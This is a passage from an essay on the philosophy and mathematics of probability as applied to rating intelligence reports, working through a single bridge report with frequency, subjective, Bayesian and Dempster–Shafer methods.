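Hans Reichenbach, who also defined probability as the limit of a frequency, proposed a way for the commander to apply it to a single report. In *The Theory of Probability* (English edition, 1949), he agreed that a single event has no frequency, but he allowed people to speak of its probability in a sense transferred from the class. "This report is true" is then a posit, a statement that someone treats as true without knowing whether it is. Its weight is the frequency of true reports in the class. A staff that posits the truth of many such reports will be right about as often as the weight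 indicates.

This comes close to Ramsey's argument about habits and has the same limit, which is that it justifies only a policy. A commander who will make only one decision of this kind is assured only that the policy is a good one. That may be all anyone can offer, though it is less than the phrase "the probability that this report is true" seems to imply.

Other philosophers locate the probability in whatever produces the results. Charles Peirce wrote in 1910 that a die has a "would-be", comparable to a person's habit, and Karl Popper developed the idea in the 1950s to make sense of the probability that one particular atom decays. On this propensity view, a source in its present post and with its present motives would have a tendency to report truly, and even a single report could have a probability. Critics object that the word "tendency" hardly explains what the property is, and that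 nobody can test for it in a single case. Paul Humphreys raised another difficulty in 1985. The destruction of a bridge may tend to cause a report, but a report this morning has no tendency to cause a bridge to have fallen last night, so the probability the commander needs, that of the destruction given the report, cannot be a tendency of this kind.

### Which class does the bridge report belong to?

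If the weight of a posit comes from a class, someone has to choose the class. The source's share of true reports is 0.80 overall, 0.92 on infrastructure and 0.63 on troop movements. The troop movement figure doesn't apply to the bridge report, but that report belongs both to the whole file and to its infrastructure part. It also belongs to the reports that arrived on a Tuesday and to those that reached the staff by radio, and each of these classes has its own share of true reports. Philosophers call the problem of choosing among them the reference class problem.

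Venn illustrated the reference class problem with a man called John Smith, who is thirty, lives in India and has cancer. Venn supposed that 98 in 100 men of thirty live another year, against 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 people with cancer. All three figures can be correct, and Smith belongs to all three classes, so they give different probabilities that he will survive the year. Universal statements don't conflict in this way. If no man with such a cancer lives five years, Smith will not, and no true statement about residents of India can imply that he will.

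Venn recommended a narrow class, because its members resemble the case in more respects, but one large enough for the share to be stable. Someone who starts with a very narrow class should widen it as long as the gain in numbers outweighs the loss in likeness. Reichenbach's similar rule was to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. By either rule, the natural figure for the bridge report is 0.92.

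Twelve reports is a small sample, however. If the subject did not affect this source's accuracy and its four false reports fell at random among the 20, the 12 infrastructure reports would contain at most one of them about 15% of the time. The gap between 0.92 and 0.63 could easily be due to chance. A narrower class also does not always give a better figure. Yap notes that the death rate among married men of forty may be no closer to one husband's own probability of dying than the rate for all men of forty, not least because that probability is hard to define.

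Reichenbach saw that his rule can also fail when two classes overlap. Suppose that six of the 20 reports were second-hand, that three of those were true, and that the bridge report is second-hand too. It then belongs to one class in which the share of true reports is 0.92 and another in which it is 0.50. Only one earlier report in the file was both second-hand and about infrastructure, so the share in this narrowest class is either 1 or 0, depending on whether that report was true. Both results are compatible with the totals for the two larger classes, 11 of 12 and 3 of 6, so the share in the narrowest class cannot be calculated from them.

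The best case for 0.92 depends on information outside the count. If the source works at a railway depot, sees the bridges directly and hears about troops only from drivers, the staff has a reason to expect the difference between the subjects to last. Without such a reason, 0.80 is safer. In both cases the evaluator has to judge which features of the reports matter, and the frequency view was meant to make that judgement unnecessary.

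### What the record-keeper chooses

Once the rules for counting are fixed, the count is objective. But the record-keeper chooses those rules, including which subjects the counted reports should cover.

The period also matters. If all four false reports were among the first ten, the source got 6 of its first ten right and all of its last ten, and it may have gained better access. If the four were among the last ten, it may have lost its access or changed sides. The total is 0.80 either way. Venn warned that more statistics can do harm when the conditions behind them are changing. The conditions that govern dice stay fixed, so more throws improve the estimate. The number of crimes in a country depends on the law, the police and the state of society, which change, so old figures describe conditions that no longer hold. An agent's reports are much more like crimes than dice throws, because the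 agent's access and loyalties can change.

The record-keeper also decides which reports count as true. If the source reports a bridge destroyed and a photograph shows one span down and infantry crossing on planks, the record-keeper could reasonably record the report as true or false. If two of the 16 true reports out of 20 are like this, the record is 0.80 with them counted as true, 0.70 with them counted as false, and 14 out of 18, or 0.78, with them left out. The record-keeper must also decide whether a message with five statements is one report or five.

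The largest gap in a source's record is usually the reports that the staff cannot check. If the source has sent 50 reports and the staff could check only 20, of which 16 were true, the share of true reports among all 50 could be anywhere from 0.32 (16/50) to 0.92 (46/50). This would matter less if the checked reports were a random sample, but they rarely are. A photograph can confirm the state of a bridge more easily than the movement of a battalion at night. In this file, infrastructure makes up 60% of the checked reports. If it makes up only a quarter of everything the source sends, and the source is as accurate on each subject as in the checked reports, its overall share of true reports is 0.70.

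Selection among sources can also make their records look too good. If a staff drops agents after early mistakes, some of those it keeps will have started well by luck. Of 100 worthless sources who are right half the time, about six will get their first four reports right, so a correct count will give them perfect records.

### A source that buys trust

These distortions are unintentional, but an enemy service that controls a source can also distort its record on purpose. It lets the source send accurate reports on minor matters until the staff trusts it, then uses it to tell one important lie. If a source has told the truth 20 times and now lies about the bridge, its record is 20 out of 20 when the commander reads the report. Once the lie is counted, the record is 20 out of 21, or about 0.95, which is still better than the honest source's 16 out of 20.

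Even in an endless series of reports, a source that lies once and otherwise tells the truth has a limiting frequency of truth of exactly 1, because a finite number of exceptions does not change a limit. The randomness condition exposes a source that lies in a regular pattern, but not one that lies only once. The natural remedy is to narrow the class to something like "reports on which a commander would risk a column of troops", but that class may be empty until the lie arrives.

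Venn was a frequentist, but he did not think a person should judge a witness by an average. A listener who knew that a witness lies one time in ten would still consider the tone of voice, the circumstances and whether the witness had anything to gain, and would be right to let these override the figure. Relying on the average would be like using a mortality table to predict how long a soldier will live during a battle. Venn kept averages for groups, where individual peculiarities matter less, as in comparing two hospitals. A staff could similarly use shares of true reports to compare two networks of agents without using them to judge a single message.

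For the bridge report, Venn's advice means asking who gains if the column takes the other road. The file doesn't contain the answer, but the staff can reread the earlier reports with the same question in mind. True reports that the enemy could allow without harming itself, such as one about a bridge that aircraft were about to photograph anyway, are weak evidence of whether the enemy controls the source. If only three of the 16 true reports revealed anything the enemy would have wanted to hide, the staff has only those three with which to judge the source's loyalty.

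## Theorems that connect belief with frequency

Coherence alone doesn't tie an evaluator's beliefs to a source's record. If 16 of the source's 20 past reports were true, she could still give the next one a probability of 0.1. De Finetti showed that her beliefs will follow the record if she also makes a certain judgement about the reports.

### Exchangeable reports

An evaluator regards reports as exchangeable if the order of the true and false ones makes no difference to the probability of the series. For example, if two of three reports are true, the false one may have come first, second or third, and the evaluator gives these three arrangements the same probability. The same must hold for series of every length.

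She need not regard the reports as independent. If she did, 16 true reports would not change her probability for the next one. Suppose instead she thinks the source is equally likely to be a good observer, who is right 90% of the time, or a guesser, who is right half the time. Her probability that the first report is true is (0.9 + 0.5)/2, or 0.70. Her probability that the first two are both true is (0.81 + 0.25)/2, or 0.53. After one true report, her probability for the second is therefore 0.53/0.70, or 0.76, because a true report makes it more likely that the source is the good observer. The order of the reports still has no effect, since every arrangement of two true reports and one false one has a probability of about 0.10.

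In this example she starts with possible rates of true reports and ends with exchangeable opinions. De Finetti's representation theorem, which he explained at length in *La prévision* (1937), goes the other way. If someone regards an endless series of reports as exchangeable, her probabilities are the same as if she believed in a fixed but unknown rate θ, with each report true at that rate independently of the others, and had spread her belief over the possible values of θ:

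P(a given series with r true and n − r false reports) = ∫ θ^r (1 − θ)^(n − r) dF(θ), taken from θ = 0 to θ = 1

The expression θ^r (1 − θ)^(n − r) is the probability of the series if the rate is θ. F describes how she spreads her belief over the rates, and the integral averages these probabilities, weighted by that belief. In the example, F puts half the weight on 0.9 and half on 0.5. *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity* (Poirier, 2010) describes such beliefs as mixtures of independent coin-tossing experiments.

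The evaluator doesn't have to think θ exists. As Dawid notes, de Finetti wanted to assign probabilities only to things people can observe, and nobody can observe θ. The theorem let him treat the statistician's "unknown rate" as a way of calculating with opinions about reports. Gillies's *The subjective theory* contrasts him with Ramsey, who was willing to accept a second, objective kind of probability for cases such as the decay of a uranium atom.

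The series must be infinite, or at least open to indefinite extension. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *De Finetti theorem* notes that the result fails for finite series. Suppose an evaluator knows that exactly one of two reports is true, but not which. She gives "true, false" and "false, true" a probability of 1/2 each, so the reports are exchangeable. But if reports are independently true at a rate θ, the probability of "true, false" is θ(1 − θ), which is never more than 1/4, and no mixture of rates can raise it above that.

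### Learning from 16 in 20

The opinion that F represents before any reports come in is called a prior. The simplest choice is the uniform prior, which spreads belief evenly over all rates from 0 to 1. The probability that the next report is true, after r true reports out of n, is then the ratio of two of de Finetti's integrals, one for the record with a further true report and one for the record alone:

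P(next report true) = (r + 1) / (n + 2)

For the bridge source this gives 17/22, or 0.77. It is a little below the observed 0.80 because the evaluator started at 0.50.

A sceptic might start with a lower probability that a report is true. Statisticians often use a Beta(a, b) prior, where a and b work like counts of true and false reports already seen. The forecast is then (r + a)/(n + a + b), and the uniform prior is Beta(1, 1). A sceptic with a Beta(2, 8) prior behaves as if she had already seen two true reports and eight false ones. After the same 20 reports, her probability that the next one is true is 18/30, or 0.60.

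| Record | Uniform prior | Beta(2, 8) prior |
|---|---|---|
| No reports | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 16 true of 20 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 160 true of 200 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 1,600 true of 2,000 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

After 20 reports the two evaluators' forecasts still differ by 0.17, and much of that difference comes from where they started. After 200 they differ by less than 0.03. Dawid's general result is that a person with exchangeable opinions is certain that the gap between her forecast and the observed share of true reports will shrink to zero as reports accumulate. He argues that only the subjective view explains why people should use frequencies to estimate probabilities. A frequentist can reply that this explanation depends on a judgement of exchangeability, which is just as hard to justify as the choice of a reference class. That seems fair, but the subjective account at least makes the judgement explicit.

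### When opinions stay apart

A long record doesn't make evaluators' forecasts converge if one of them has ruled out the source's actual rate of true reports. After 16 true reports out of 20, the evaluator who allowed only rates of 0.9 and 0.5 will give the next report a 0.88 probability of being true. If the source goes on being right 80% of the time, her forecast will settle at 0.9, the nearer of her two rates, rather than 0.8.

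Evaluators may also disagree about whether the order of the reports matters. If all four false reports were among the last ten, an evaluator who regards all 20 as exchangeable still says 0.77. A colleague who thinks the source lost its access halfway through the file, and so applies a uniform prior only to the last ten reports, gets 7/12, or 0.58. If the four false reports had been among the first ten, he would have said 11/12, or 0.92. Both evaluators are coherent, and they can keep disagreeing for as long as the source keeps changing.

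The same evidence can even move two evaluators in opposite directions. Suppose that a source has a perfect record of 20 true reports and now sends an important one. An evaluator who started with a uniform prior and treats the reports as exchangeable has raised her probability that the important report is true from 0.50 to 21/22, or about 0.95. A counter-intelligence officer began with a 10% suspicion that the enemy controls the source and is building up trust for one important lie. He thinks that an honest source would be right 95% of the time, and so would get all 20 reports right only 36% of the time, whereas a controlled source would always do so. The perfect record therefore raises his suspicion to 24% and lowers his probability that the important report is true from 0.86 to 0.73. His response is reasonable because he never considered the important report exchangeable with the other 20.

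Dawid gives an example in which everyone accepts exchangeability but the answer is still unclear. Many students take many examinations, and someone asks for the probability that Thomas will fail statistics. The answer could be Thomas's failure rate on other papers, the failure rate of other students in statistics, or some combination, such as the sum of those two rates minus the overall rate. A staff with many sources faces the same choice. If this source is right 80% of the time, all sources together are right 70% of the time on infrastructure, and the rate for all reports is 60%, that formula gives 0.90 for the bridge report. Dawid rightly puts question marks after the formula, since judging the reports exchangeable gives no reason to prefer one formula over another. The reference class problem remains, as a question about which reports are exchangeable with which.

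### Matching a known chance

De Finetti's evaluator behaves as if there were a rate. The philosopher David Lewis thought that objective chances really exist, and asked how a reasonable person's beliefs should relate to them. Lewis (1980), in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, answered with what he called the Principal Principle. In simplified form:

C(A, given that the chance of A is x, and given E) = x

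Here C is a reasonable person's degree of belief before seeing any evidence, and E is any "admissible" evidence, meaning evidence that bears on A only through A's chance.

Lewis supported the principle with questions about a coin toss at noon. Someone who is sure that the coin is fair should believe to degree 0.5 that it will land heads. If she hears that it landed heads in 86 of 100 earlier tosses but remains sure that it is fair, her degree of belief should stay at 0.5, because those tosses matter only as evidence about the chance. But if it is now afternoon and a fairly reliable witness tells her that the coin landed heads, her degree of belief should be well above 0.5. The witness's evidence is inadmissible because it concerns the outcome.

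In the last question she is unsure of the chance. She believes to degree 0.27 that it is 0.50, to degree 0.22 that it is 0.35, and to degree 0.51 that it is 0.80. Her degree of belief in heads should then be:

0.27 × 0.50 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.80 = 0.62

This is the same weighted average as in de Finetti's formula, but θ is now a real property of the coin, and her opinion about it can be true or false. The principle also determines how strongly a source's record counts as evidence. If a source has a 0.8 chance of being right each time, independently, the chance of exactly 16 true reports in 20 is 0.218, compared with 0.0046 if the chance each time is 0.5. Everyone who accepts the principle must agree that the record favours the first hypothesis over the second by a factor of 47, however likely they first thought each one, but de Finetti would not accept this as a fact about the source.

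The principle is harder to apply to the bridge. Lewis held that "What's past is no longer chancy", so the chance that the bridge fell last night is now either 0 or 1, and the commander doesn't know which. The principle fits a report that the source has yet to send, if such a report has a chance of being true in the way that a tritium atom has a chance of decaying. Once the report arrives, its content is evidence too. If a source with a 0.8 chance of being right reports the destruction of a bridge, and the staff knows that the river has no bridges, the staff should not give the report a credence of 0.8.

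Much therefore depends on which evidence is admissible, and Lewis gave sufficient conditions for admissibility but did not define it. Meacham, in *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance*, notes that Lewis later replaced the principle with a variant. Wallmann and Williamson (2019) argue that the principle is in deeper tension with the view that conditional degrees of belief are conditional probabilities. These disputes concern the principle's exact form and its place in a subjective theory, but few people would bet against a chance they were sure of if they had no other evidence.

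Philosophers have proposed the same kind of rule for other guides to belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one for experts. If an expert gives rain a probability of 0.1, someone who defers to her also adopts 0.1. A commander who bases a plan on an evaluator's probability of 0.8 treats her as an expert in this sense, and her past scores are evidence of whether she deserves that deference.

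### Are the scores calibrated?

An evaluator is calibrated if her stated probabilities agree with the outcomes, so that about 80% of the reports she scores at 0.8 prove true. Suppose she scored 50 reports at 0.8 and 35 of them, or 70%, proved true. On this record she is overconfident. The evidence is not overwhelming, since 50 independent reports, each with a 0.8 probability of being true, would include 35 or fewer true ones about 6% of the time.

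De Finetti's squared penalty gives the cost of her overconfidence. The 35 true reports cost 0.04 each and the 15 false ones 0.64 each, a total of 11.0. Had she scored all of them at 0.7, the total would have been 10.5. Dawid shows how to split any such total into two parts. For each group of n reports that received the same score π, with a share ρ of them true:

total penalty = n(π − ρ)² + nρ(1 − ρ)

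The first part, here 50 × 0.01 = 0.5, is the penalty for poor calibration. The second, 50 × 0.21 = 10.5, is the penalty for poor refinement, which is small when the share of true reports in each group is close to 0 or 1. In Dawid's example of 14 forecasts, poor calibration accounts for 0.687 of a total of 2.764, and poor refinement for the other 2.077.

Calibration by itself is a weak test. Suppose three evaluators score the same 100 reports, of which 70 are true. Anna gives every report 0.7. Ben and Carla both divide the reports into 50 stronger ones, of which 45 are true, and 50 weaker ones, of which 25 are true, but Ben's scores for these groups differ from Carla's.

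| Evaluator | Scores | Calibration penalty | Refinement penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.70 for all | 0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Ben | 0.90 and 0.50 | 0 | 17.0 | 17.0 |
| Carla | 0.95 and 0.40 | 0.6 | 17.0 | 17.6 |

Anna is perfectly calibrated, but her scores don't help a commander choose which reports to act on. Carla's scores are slightly miscalibrated but more useful, and a reader who knew her record could correct them. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) makes the same point about a weather forecaster who always gives the long-term frequency of rain.

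An evaluator can also fake calibration. The evaluator who scored 50 reports at 0.8, of which 35 were true, could give the same score to 25 further reports that she considers almost certain. If all 25 prove true, her record at 0.8 becomes 60 out of 75, or exactly 80%. The squared penalty discourages this, because she incurs a penalty of 0.04 on each of those reports, compared with 0.0001 for an honest score of 0.99.

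A proper scoring rule is a penalty under which people expect to do best by stating their real degrees of belief. Two examples are the squared penalty and the logarithmic score, which is −ln q, where q is the probability that the evaluator gave to what actually happened. Different proper rules can rank evaluators differently. Suppose that nine of ten reports are true, and that one evaluator gives each report a 0.99 probability of being true while another gives each 0.70. The first evaluator has the lower total squared penalty (0.98 against 1.30), but the second has the lower total logarithmic score (4.41 against 4.70), because the logarithmic rule is much harsher on someone who was nearly certain and wrong. A staff should therefore choose its rule before it knows the results.

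### Dawid's theorem

Dawid proved in 1982 that, under certain conditions, a coherent evaluator must be certain that she is well calibrated in the long run. Suppose that she scores reports one after another and learns whether each is true before she scores the next. Consider any infinite set of these reports selected by a rule that uses only what she knew before each outcome, such as all those she scored near 0.8 or all those that followed a false report. She must be certain that, in the long run, the share of true reports in the set will match her average score for it.

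The proof relies on her scores already reflecting everything she expects. If she expected her next score to be too high, she would have given a lower one. She therefore expects the difference between each outcome and its score to average zero, whatever has happened so far, and the differences to cancel out over a long series.

Suppose an analyst has scored 5,000 reports at 0.8 and only 3,500 have proved true. She would naturally read her future 0.8s as 0.7s. But she already knew her record when she scored the latest report, so she would be giving it two probabilities on the same evidence. Dawid concluded that anyone who recalibrates such forecasts is incoherent. He also thought that a sensible person would recalibrate anyway, as she would with a statistical program that kept going wrong, and he wrote that the result had shaken his confidence in coherence as a universal standard.

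In a comment published with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane accepted the theorem but was not alarmed by it. The theorem assumes that a forecaster has a complete set of opinions. She would therefore need a perfect memory and would have to decide in advance how to respond to any news that might ever reach her, including scientific theories that nobody has yet proposed. Kadane is right that no real evaluator can do this. This makes an evaluator's recalibration easier to excuse, but it also means that her coherence is no evidence that she is well calibrated.

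Dawid had asked whether a coherent set of opinions could be immune to miscalibration, whatever happened. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none could. To see the difficulty, suppose an enemy controls a source and can predict the evaluator's scores. He sends a false report whenever she will score it at 0.5 or more, and a true one whenever she will score it lower. Her scores will then be miscalibrated even if her opinions are coherent.

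Dawid's theorem requires feedback, which intelligence staffs often lack. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) reviewed the case in which an evaluator doesn't learn the outcomes as she goes. She then expects to be calibrated on a set of exchangeable reports only if she regards them as independent. For example, if she thinks her source is equally likely to be right 90% or 50% of the time, then without feedback she must score every report at 0.70. But she is sure that the share of true reports will be close to either 0.9 or 0.5, and therefore that her scores will be miscalibrated.

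Calibration on the whole series can also hide a pattern. Suppose a source endlessly repeats four true reports followed by a lie. Under the uniform prior, an evaluator's scores settle at 0.80, which is also the share of true reports, so she appears calibrated. But only 75% of the reports that follow a true one are true, while every report that follows a lie is true. Sorting the reports by what came before them, as Dawid recommended, shows that she was wrong to treat them as exchangeable.

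In his later lecture, Dawid considered two forecasters who pass every test of this kind that a computer could carry out. If they have the same information, their forecasts must eventually agree. The forecasts they agree on would be a kind of objective probability, relative to that information, and defining it doesn't require an endlessly repeated experiment. But no general method can compute these forecasts, and Dawid accepted that people may never discover them.

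### What a staff can check

A rating scheme benefits because belief scores can be checked in public. Anyone who has the scores and the outcomes can calculate the penalties, and will get the same result whatever they think probability is. This requires the evaluator to state a number. A staff can count how many reports rated 2, "probably true", proved true, but it can't tell whether the evaluators were overconfident unless that rating stands for some probability.

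The check needs many reports, since one false report doesn't show that a score of 0.8 was a mistake. Even 50 reports leave room for doubt, as the 6% figure showed. If she scores 200 reports at 0.8 and the share of true ones is still 70%, the doubt is much smaller, because independent reports that deserved 0.8 would produce a share that low only about once in 2,000 times. Lad (1984), in *The calibration question*, goes further and argues that long-run frequency has no bearing on the evaluation of any single event. He treats calibration as a property of a person's whole body of opinion.

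Comparing totals is also fair only if the evaluators scored the same reports, or equally difficult ones. Even a perfectly calibrated evaluator expects a penalty of 0.25 on a report she scores at 0.5, but only 0.05 on one she scores at 0.95. An evaluator who receives only well-confirmed reports will therefore look better than a colleague who handles rumours.

The check also comes after the event, and only for reports whose truth somebody later establishes. When the evaluator gives the bridge report 0.8, the commander can look up how her earlier scores turned out. This score can count in her record only after a patrol or a photograph has established the state of the bridge, and by then the column may have taken the other road.

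## Formal models for scoring a report

The commander needs a score for the bridge report before the patrol comes back. Statisticians and computer scientists have proposed several ways to calculate one from what the staff already knows, and these give scores from 0.31 to 0.80. Most of the difference depends on whether the calculation includes the probability, before any report, that the bridge was down.

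### Bayes' rule

Suppose that, before the report arrives, the evaluator gives a probability of 0.10 to the destruction of the bridge last night. This is her prior. She also thinks that the source would report the destruction with probability 0.8 if it had happened, and would wrongly report it with probability 0.2 if the bridge were still standing. Bayes' rule, which follows from the definition of conditional probability, gives:

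P(destroyed given the report) = (0.10 × 0.8) / (0.10 × 0.8 + 0.90 × 0.2) = 0.08 / 0.26 = 0.31

The answer is so low because false alarms outnumber true reports. In 1,000 nights like this one, the bridge falls on 100, and the source reports 80 of these. The bridge stands on the other 900, and the source falsely reports its destruction on 180 of them. Of the 260 reports of destruction, 80 are true, or 31%.

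The strength of the report as evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the report is if its content is true than if it is false. Here that is 0.8/0.2, or 4. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by 4 gives 4 to 9, which is 0.31 again. A source that noticed 40% of destroyed bridges and raised false alarms about 10% of standing ones would have the same ratio and deserve the same weight. For an unlikely event, false alarms matter most. Cutting their rate from 0.2 to 0.1 would raise the result to 0.47, whereas raising the detection rate from 0.8 to 0.9 would raise it only to 0.33.

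Analysts who reason by intuition tend to overlook false alarms. Pope, Jøsang and McAnally (2006), in *Formal Methods of Countering Deception and Misperception in Intelligence Analysis*, repeat an example from Stech and Elässer about krypton gas detected in an oil-rich Middle Eastern country. An analyst may conclude that the country is probably enriching uranium, but engineers also use krypton to find pipeline leaks, so the gas could well be there without a nuclear programme. Pope and his co-authors think this mistake is most likely when the evidence looks like a cause of what the analyst is trying to infer. Analysts then estimate the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, instead of the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis, which the method requires.

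The meaning of the 0.31 depends on where its three inputs came from. If the staff had counted nights, destroyed bridges and false alarms, it would be a relative frequency, the share of such reports that are true. In practice nobody has a record of 1,000 similar nights, so the 0.10 is the evaluator's opinion. That makes the 0.31 her degree of belief, even if the source's error rates come from a file.

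### What a record of 80% leaves out

The 0.8 in this calculation is the share of real events that the source reports, and the calculation also uses the source's rate of false alarms. Neither figure can be taken from the source's record of 16 true reports out of 20, which gives the share of its reports that are true.

Suppose the source has to send a message every night, either "destroyed" or "standing", with the error rates above. Over the 1,000 nights, 80% of its messages are true. But only 31% of its "destroyed" messages are true, against 97% (720 of 740) of its "standing" messages. If the bridge fell on half of the nights, 80% of the "destroyed" messages would be true as well. With these error rates, the source's overall accuracy equals the accuracy of its "destroyed" messages only in that case.

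Most agents don't send a message every night to say that nothing has happened. They report events, so their files contain few messages of the "standing" kind. To get a likelihood ratio from such a file, the staff would need to know the base rate, meaning the share of all the events the source could have reported that really took place. Sixteen true reports against four false ones are odds of 4 to 1, and these odds are the product of the base-rate odds and the likelihood ratio. The same file therefore fits very different sources:

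| Base rate behind the file | Likelihood ratio implied by 16 of 20 | Probability that the bridge is destroyed, from a prior of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 36 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 4 | 0.31 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 0.10 |

The source in the bottom row is worthless because it reports things that are usually true anyway, and would report them just as often if they were false. The source in the top row has picked out rare events with few false alarms, and its next report of a rare event deserves a probability of 0.80. To tell these sources apart, a staff would have to record the occasions when each source could have raised an alarm and didn't, and few staffs seem likely to do so.

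### How witnesses go wrong

A staff without such counts can still estimate error rates by asking how a witness might be wrong. David Schum, who wrote on evidence in law and intelligence, separated an event from the testimony about it and examined each link between them. The witness has to observe the event correctly and then report it honestly. If she sees the state of the bridge correctly with probability 0.875 and reports what she believes with probability 0.9 (otherwise stating the opposite), her report matches the facts with probability 0.875 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1, or 0.80. The second product is the probability that she is mistaken about the bridge and also misstates her belief, which makes her report correct.

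In Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann's simpler model, a reliable witness always reports the truth, and an unreliable one answers at random, as if by tossing a coin. A witness with a 0.6 probability of being reliable then reports a real destruction with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and a false one with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The bridge source has the same rates, so its probability of being "reliable" could be 0.6 or 0.8, depending on what the word means. *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources* (Haenni and Hartmann, 2005) describes this model and about twenty others, including models of witnesses who say yes to everything and witnesses who occasionally lie.

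A source under enemy control is not quite like any of these witnesses, because it would report the bridge destroyed whether or not it was, if the enemy wanted the column to take the other road. If the evaluator gives this kind of deception a probability of 0.1, the source reports destruction with probability 0.82 if the bridge is down and 0.28 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 2.9, and the probability that the bridge is down falls from 0.31 to 0.25. The suspicion also limits how much any report from this source can prove. Even if the source never made a mistake when honest, the likelihood ratio could not exceed 1/0.1, or 10, and that probability could not exceed 0.53.

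### A second report

If another source with the same error rates also reports the destruction, and its errors are independent of the first source's, the likelihood ratios multiply. The prior odds of 1 to 9 are multiplied by 16, giving odds of 16 to 9, and the probability rises to 0.64. Independence here means that, given the actual state of the bridge, a mistake by one source doesn't change the probability of a mistake by the other. The two reports will still tend to agree, because both depend on the state of the same bridge.

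A second source that merely copies the first adds no evidence. It would repeat the report whether the bridge was down or not, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.31. A source that copies only some of the time adds some evidence, but less than an independent one. If the second source repeats the first half the time and otherwise checks the bridge itself, the probability that it agrees is 0.9 if the bridge is down and 0.6 if it is standing. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which raises the probability to 0.40.

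If four messages reach the staff and all originate with one man in a café, an evaluator who treats them as independent arrives at a probability of 0.97, when it should still be 0.31. NATO guards against this error by requiring evaluators to be certain that the information comes from different sources before they rate it 1. The requirement doesn't guard against different sources with a common cause of error, such as two honest observers who both saw smoke from a decoy fire.

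Confirmation doesn't guarantee a high probability either. If the evaluator's prior had been 0.01, two independent reports would have raised it only to 0.14, yet the item would still receive a 1. This is a numerical example of Samet's puzzle about sources that confirm one another on a highly improbable item.

With these error rates, a report that the bridge is standing exactly cancels a report that it is destroyed. Only the difference between the two counts matters, so ten reports against none have the same effect as 1,010 against 1,000. Haenni and Hartmann remark that these seem to be different situations, and they are, because sources that report correctly 80% of the time should split about 1,608 to 402 over 2,010 reports. A nearly even split is a strong sign that the assumed error rates are wrong, but a calculation that holds those rates fixed cannot take this into account.

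The ratios for small pieces of evidence multiply in the same way. Suppose the staff notices four minor signs that the bridge still stands, such as lorries arriving from the far bank, each twice as likely if it stands as if it has fallen. Their combined ratio is 1 to 16, which cancels both reports and returns the probability to 0.10. Pope and colleagues use this to criticize a step in the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method Richards Heuer developed at the CIA in the 1970s. In that step, analysts discard evidence that hardly distinguishes between the hypotheses. An enemy can plant a few striking signs but may find it much harder to suppress all the faint ones.

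### Dempster–Shafer theory

An evaluator who thinks her prior of 0.10 is little more than a guess can leave it out by using the theory that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. In Shafer's example, which *Intensional Cyberforensics* (2013) quotes in part, a friend tells him that a limb has fallen on his car, and he thinks she is reliable with probability 0.9. Her statement is true if she is reliable, but may be true or false if she isn't. Her testimony therefore justifies a 0.9 degree of belief that a limb fell and a zero degree of belief that none did.

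Suppose the evaluator gives the bridge source a 0.8 probability of being reliable in this sense. She assigns a weight of 0.8 to "destroyed" and the remaining 0.2 to "destroyed or standing", which commits her to neither. The theory then produces two numbers:

- **Belief** is the total weight on whatever implies the statement. For "destroyed" it is 0.8.
- **Plausibility** is 1 minus the belief in the opposite. Nothing supports "standing", so the plausibility of "destroyed" is 1.

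The gap of 0.2, which has no counterpart in ordinary probability, represents what the evidence leaves open.

If a second independent source with the same reliability also reports the destruction, the belief rises to 0.96, because the reports fail to establish it only if both sources are unreliable, which has probability 0.2 × 0.2. The plausibility stays at 1. If the second source instead reports that the bridge is standing, they can't both be reliable. Dempster's rule for combining evidence discards that possibility, which had a weight of 0.64, and rescales the remaining 0.36. The belief in "destroyed" becomes 0.16/0.36, or 0.44, with a plausibility of 0.56.

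The theory can also take in a prior as one more piece of evidence. Haenni and Hartmann's formulas give these results:

| Evidence | Dempster–Shafer, no prior (belief to plausibility) | Dempster–Shafer, prior 0.10 | Bayes, prior 0.10 | Bayes, prior 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report of destruction | 0.80 to 1 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| Two independent reports | 0.96 to 1 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
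| One report each way | 0.44 to 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Once both methods include the prior, they nearly agree. The remaining difference comes from how they treat an unreliable source. In the Bayesian calculation, an unreliable source has definite error rates, which give a ratio of 4. In the Dempster–Shafer calculation, its behaviour is unknown, so the report is compatible with "destroyed" in every case and with "standing" only if the source is unreliable, which gives a ratio of 1/0.2, or 5. Haenni and Hartmann also allow for a prior that the evaluator doesn't fully trust. If her confidence in the 0.10 prior is 0.5, one report gives a belief of 0.70 in "destroyed" and a plausibility of 0.86.

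Haenni and Hartmann interpret the belief of 0.8 as the probability that the evidence proves the statement. On that interpretation, the number doesn't depend on how surprising the claim is, so a report from the same source that a meteorite destroyed the bridge would also get 0.8. The belief is not a lower bound on the probability that the statement is true, since an evaluator with a prior of 0.10 has a probability of 0.36 on the same report. *A Defect in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2013) notes that Shafer himself rejects reading beliefs as lower bounds, though other writers have accepted it. Smets (2000) complained that several interpretations share the theory's name, and that this explains most of the confusion in the literature. He wrote that most of them are meant to model someone's degrees of belief, understood as strength of opinion.

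Dempster's rule is for distinct and independent sources, as *Independence of Sources in Social Networks* (2018) states, so it does no better than Bayes' rule when the evaluator mistakes a copied report for an original. Small doubts about the sources can also change its result greatly. Suppose one source assigns 0.99 to "destroyed" and 0.01 to "damaged but passable", while another assigns 0.99 to "intact" and 0.01 to "damaged but passable". If the evaluator regards both as perfectly reliable, the rule gives "damaged but passable" a belief of 1. If she allows a 10% chance that each is unreliable, that belief drops to about 0.01, and "destroyed" and "intact" get 0.47 each.

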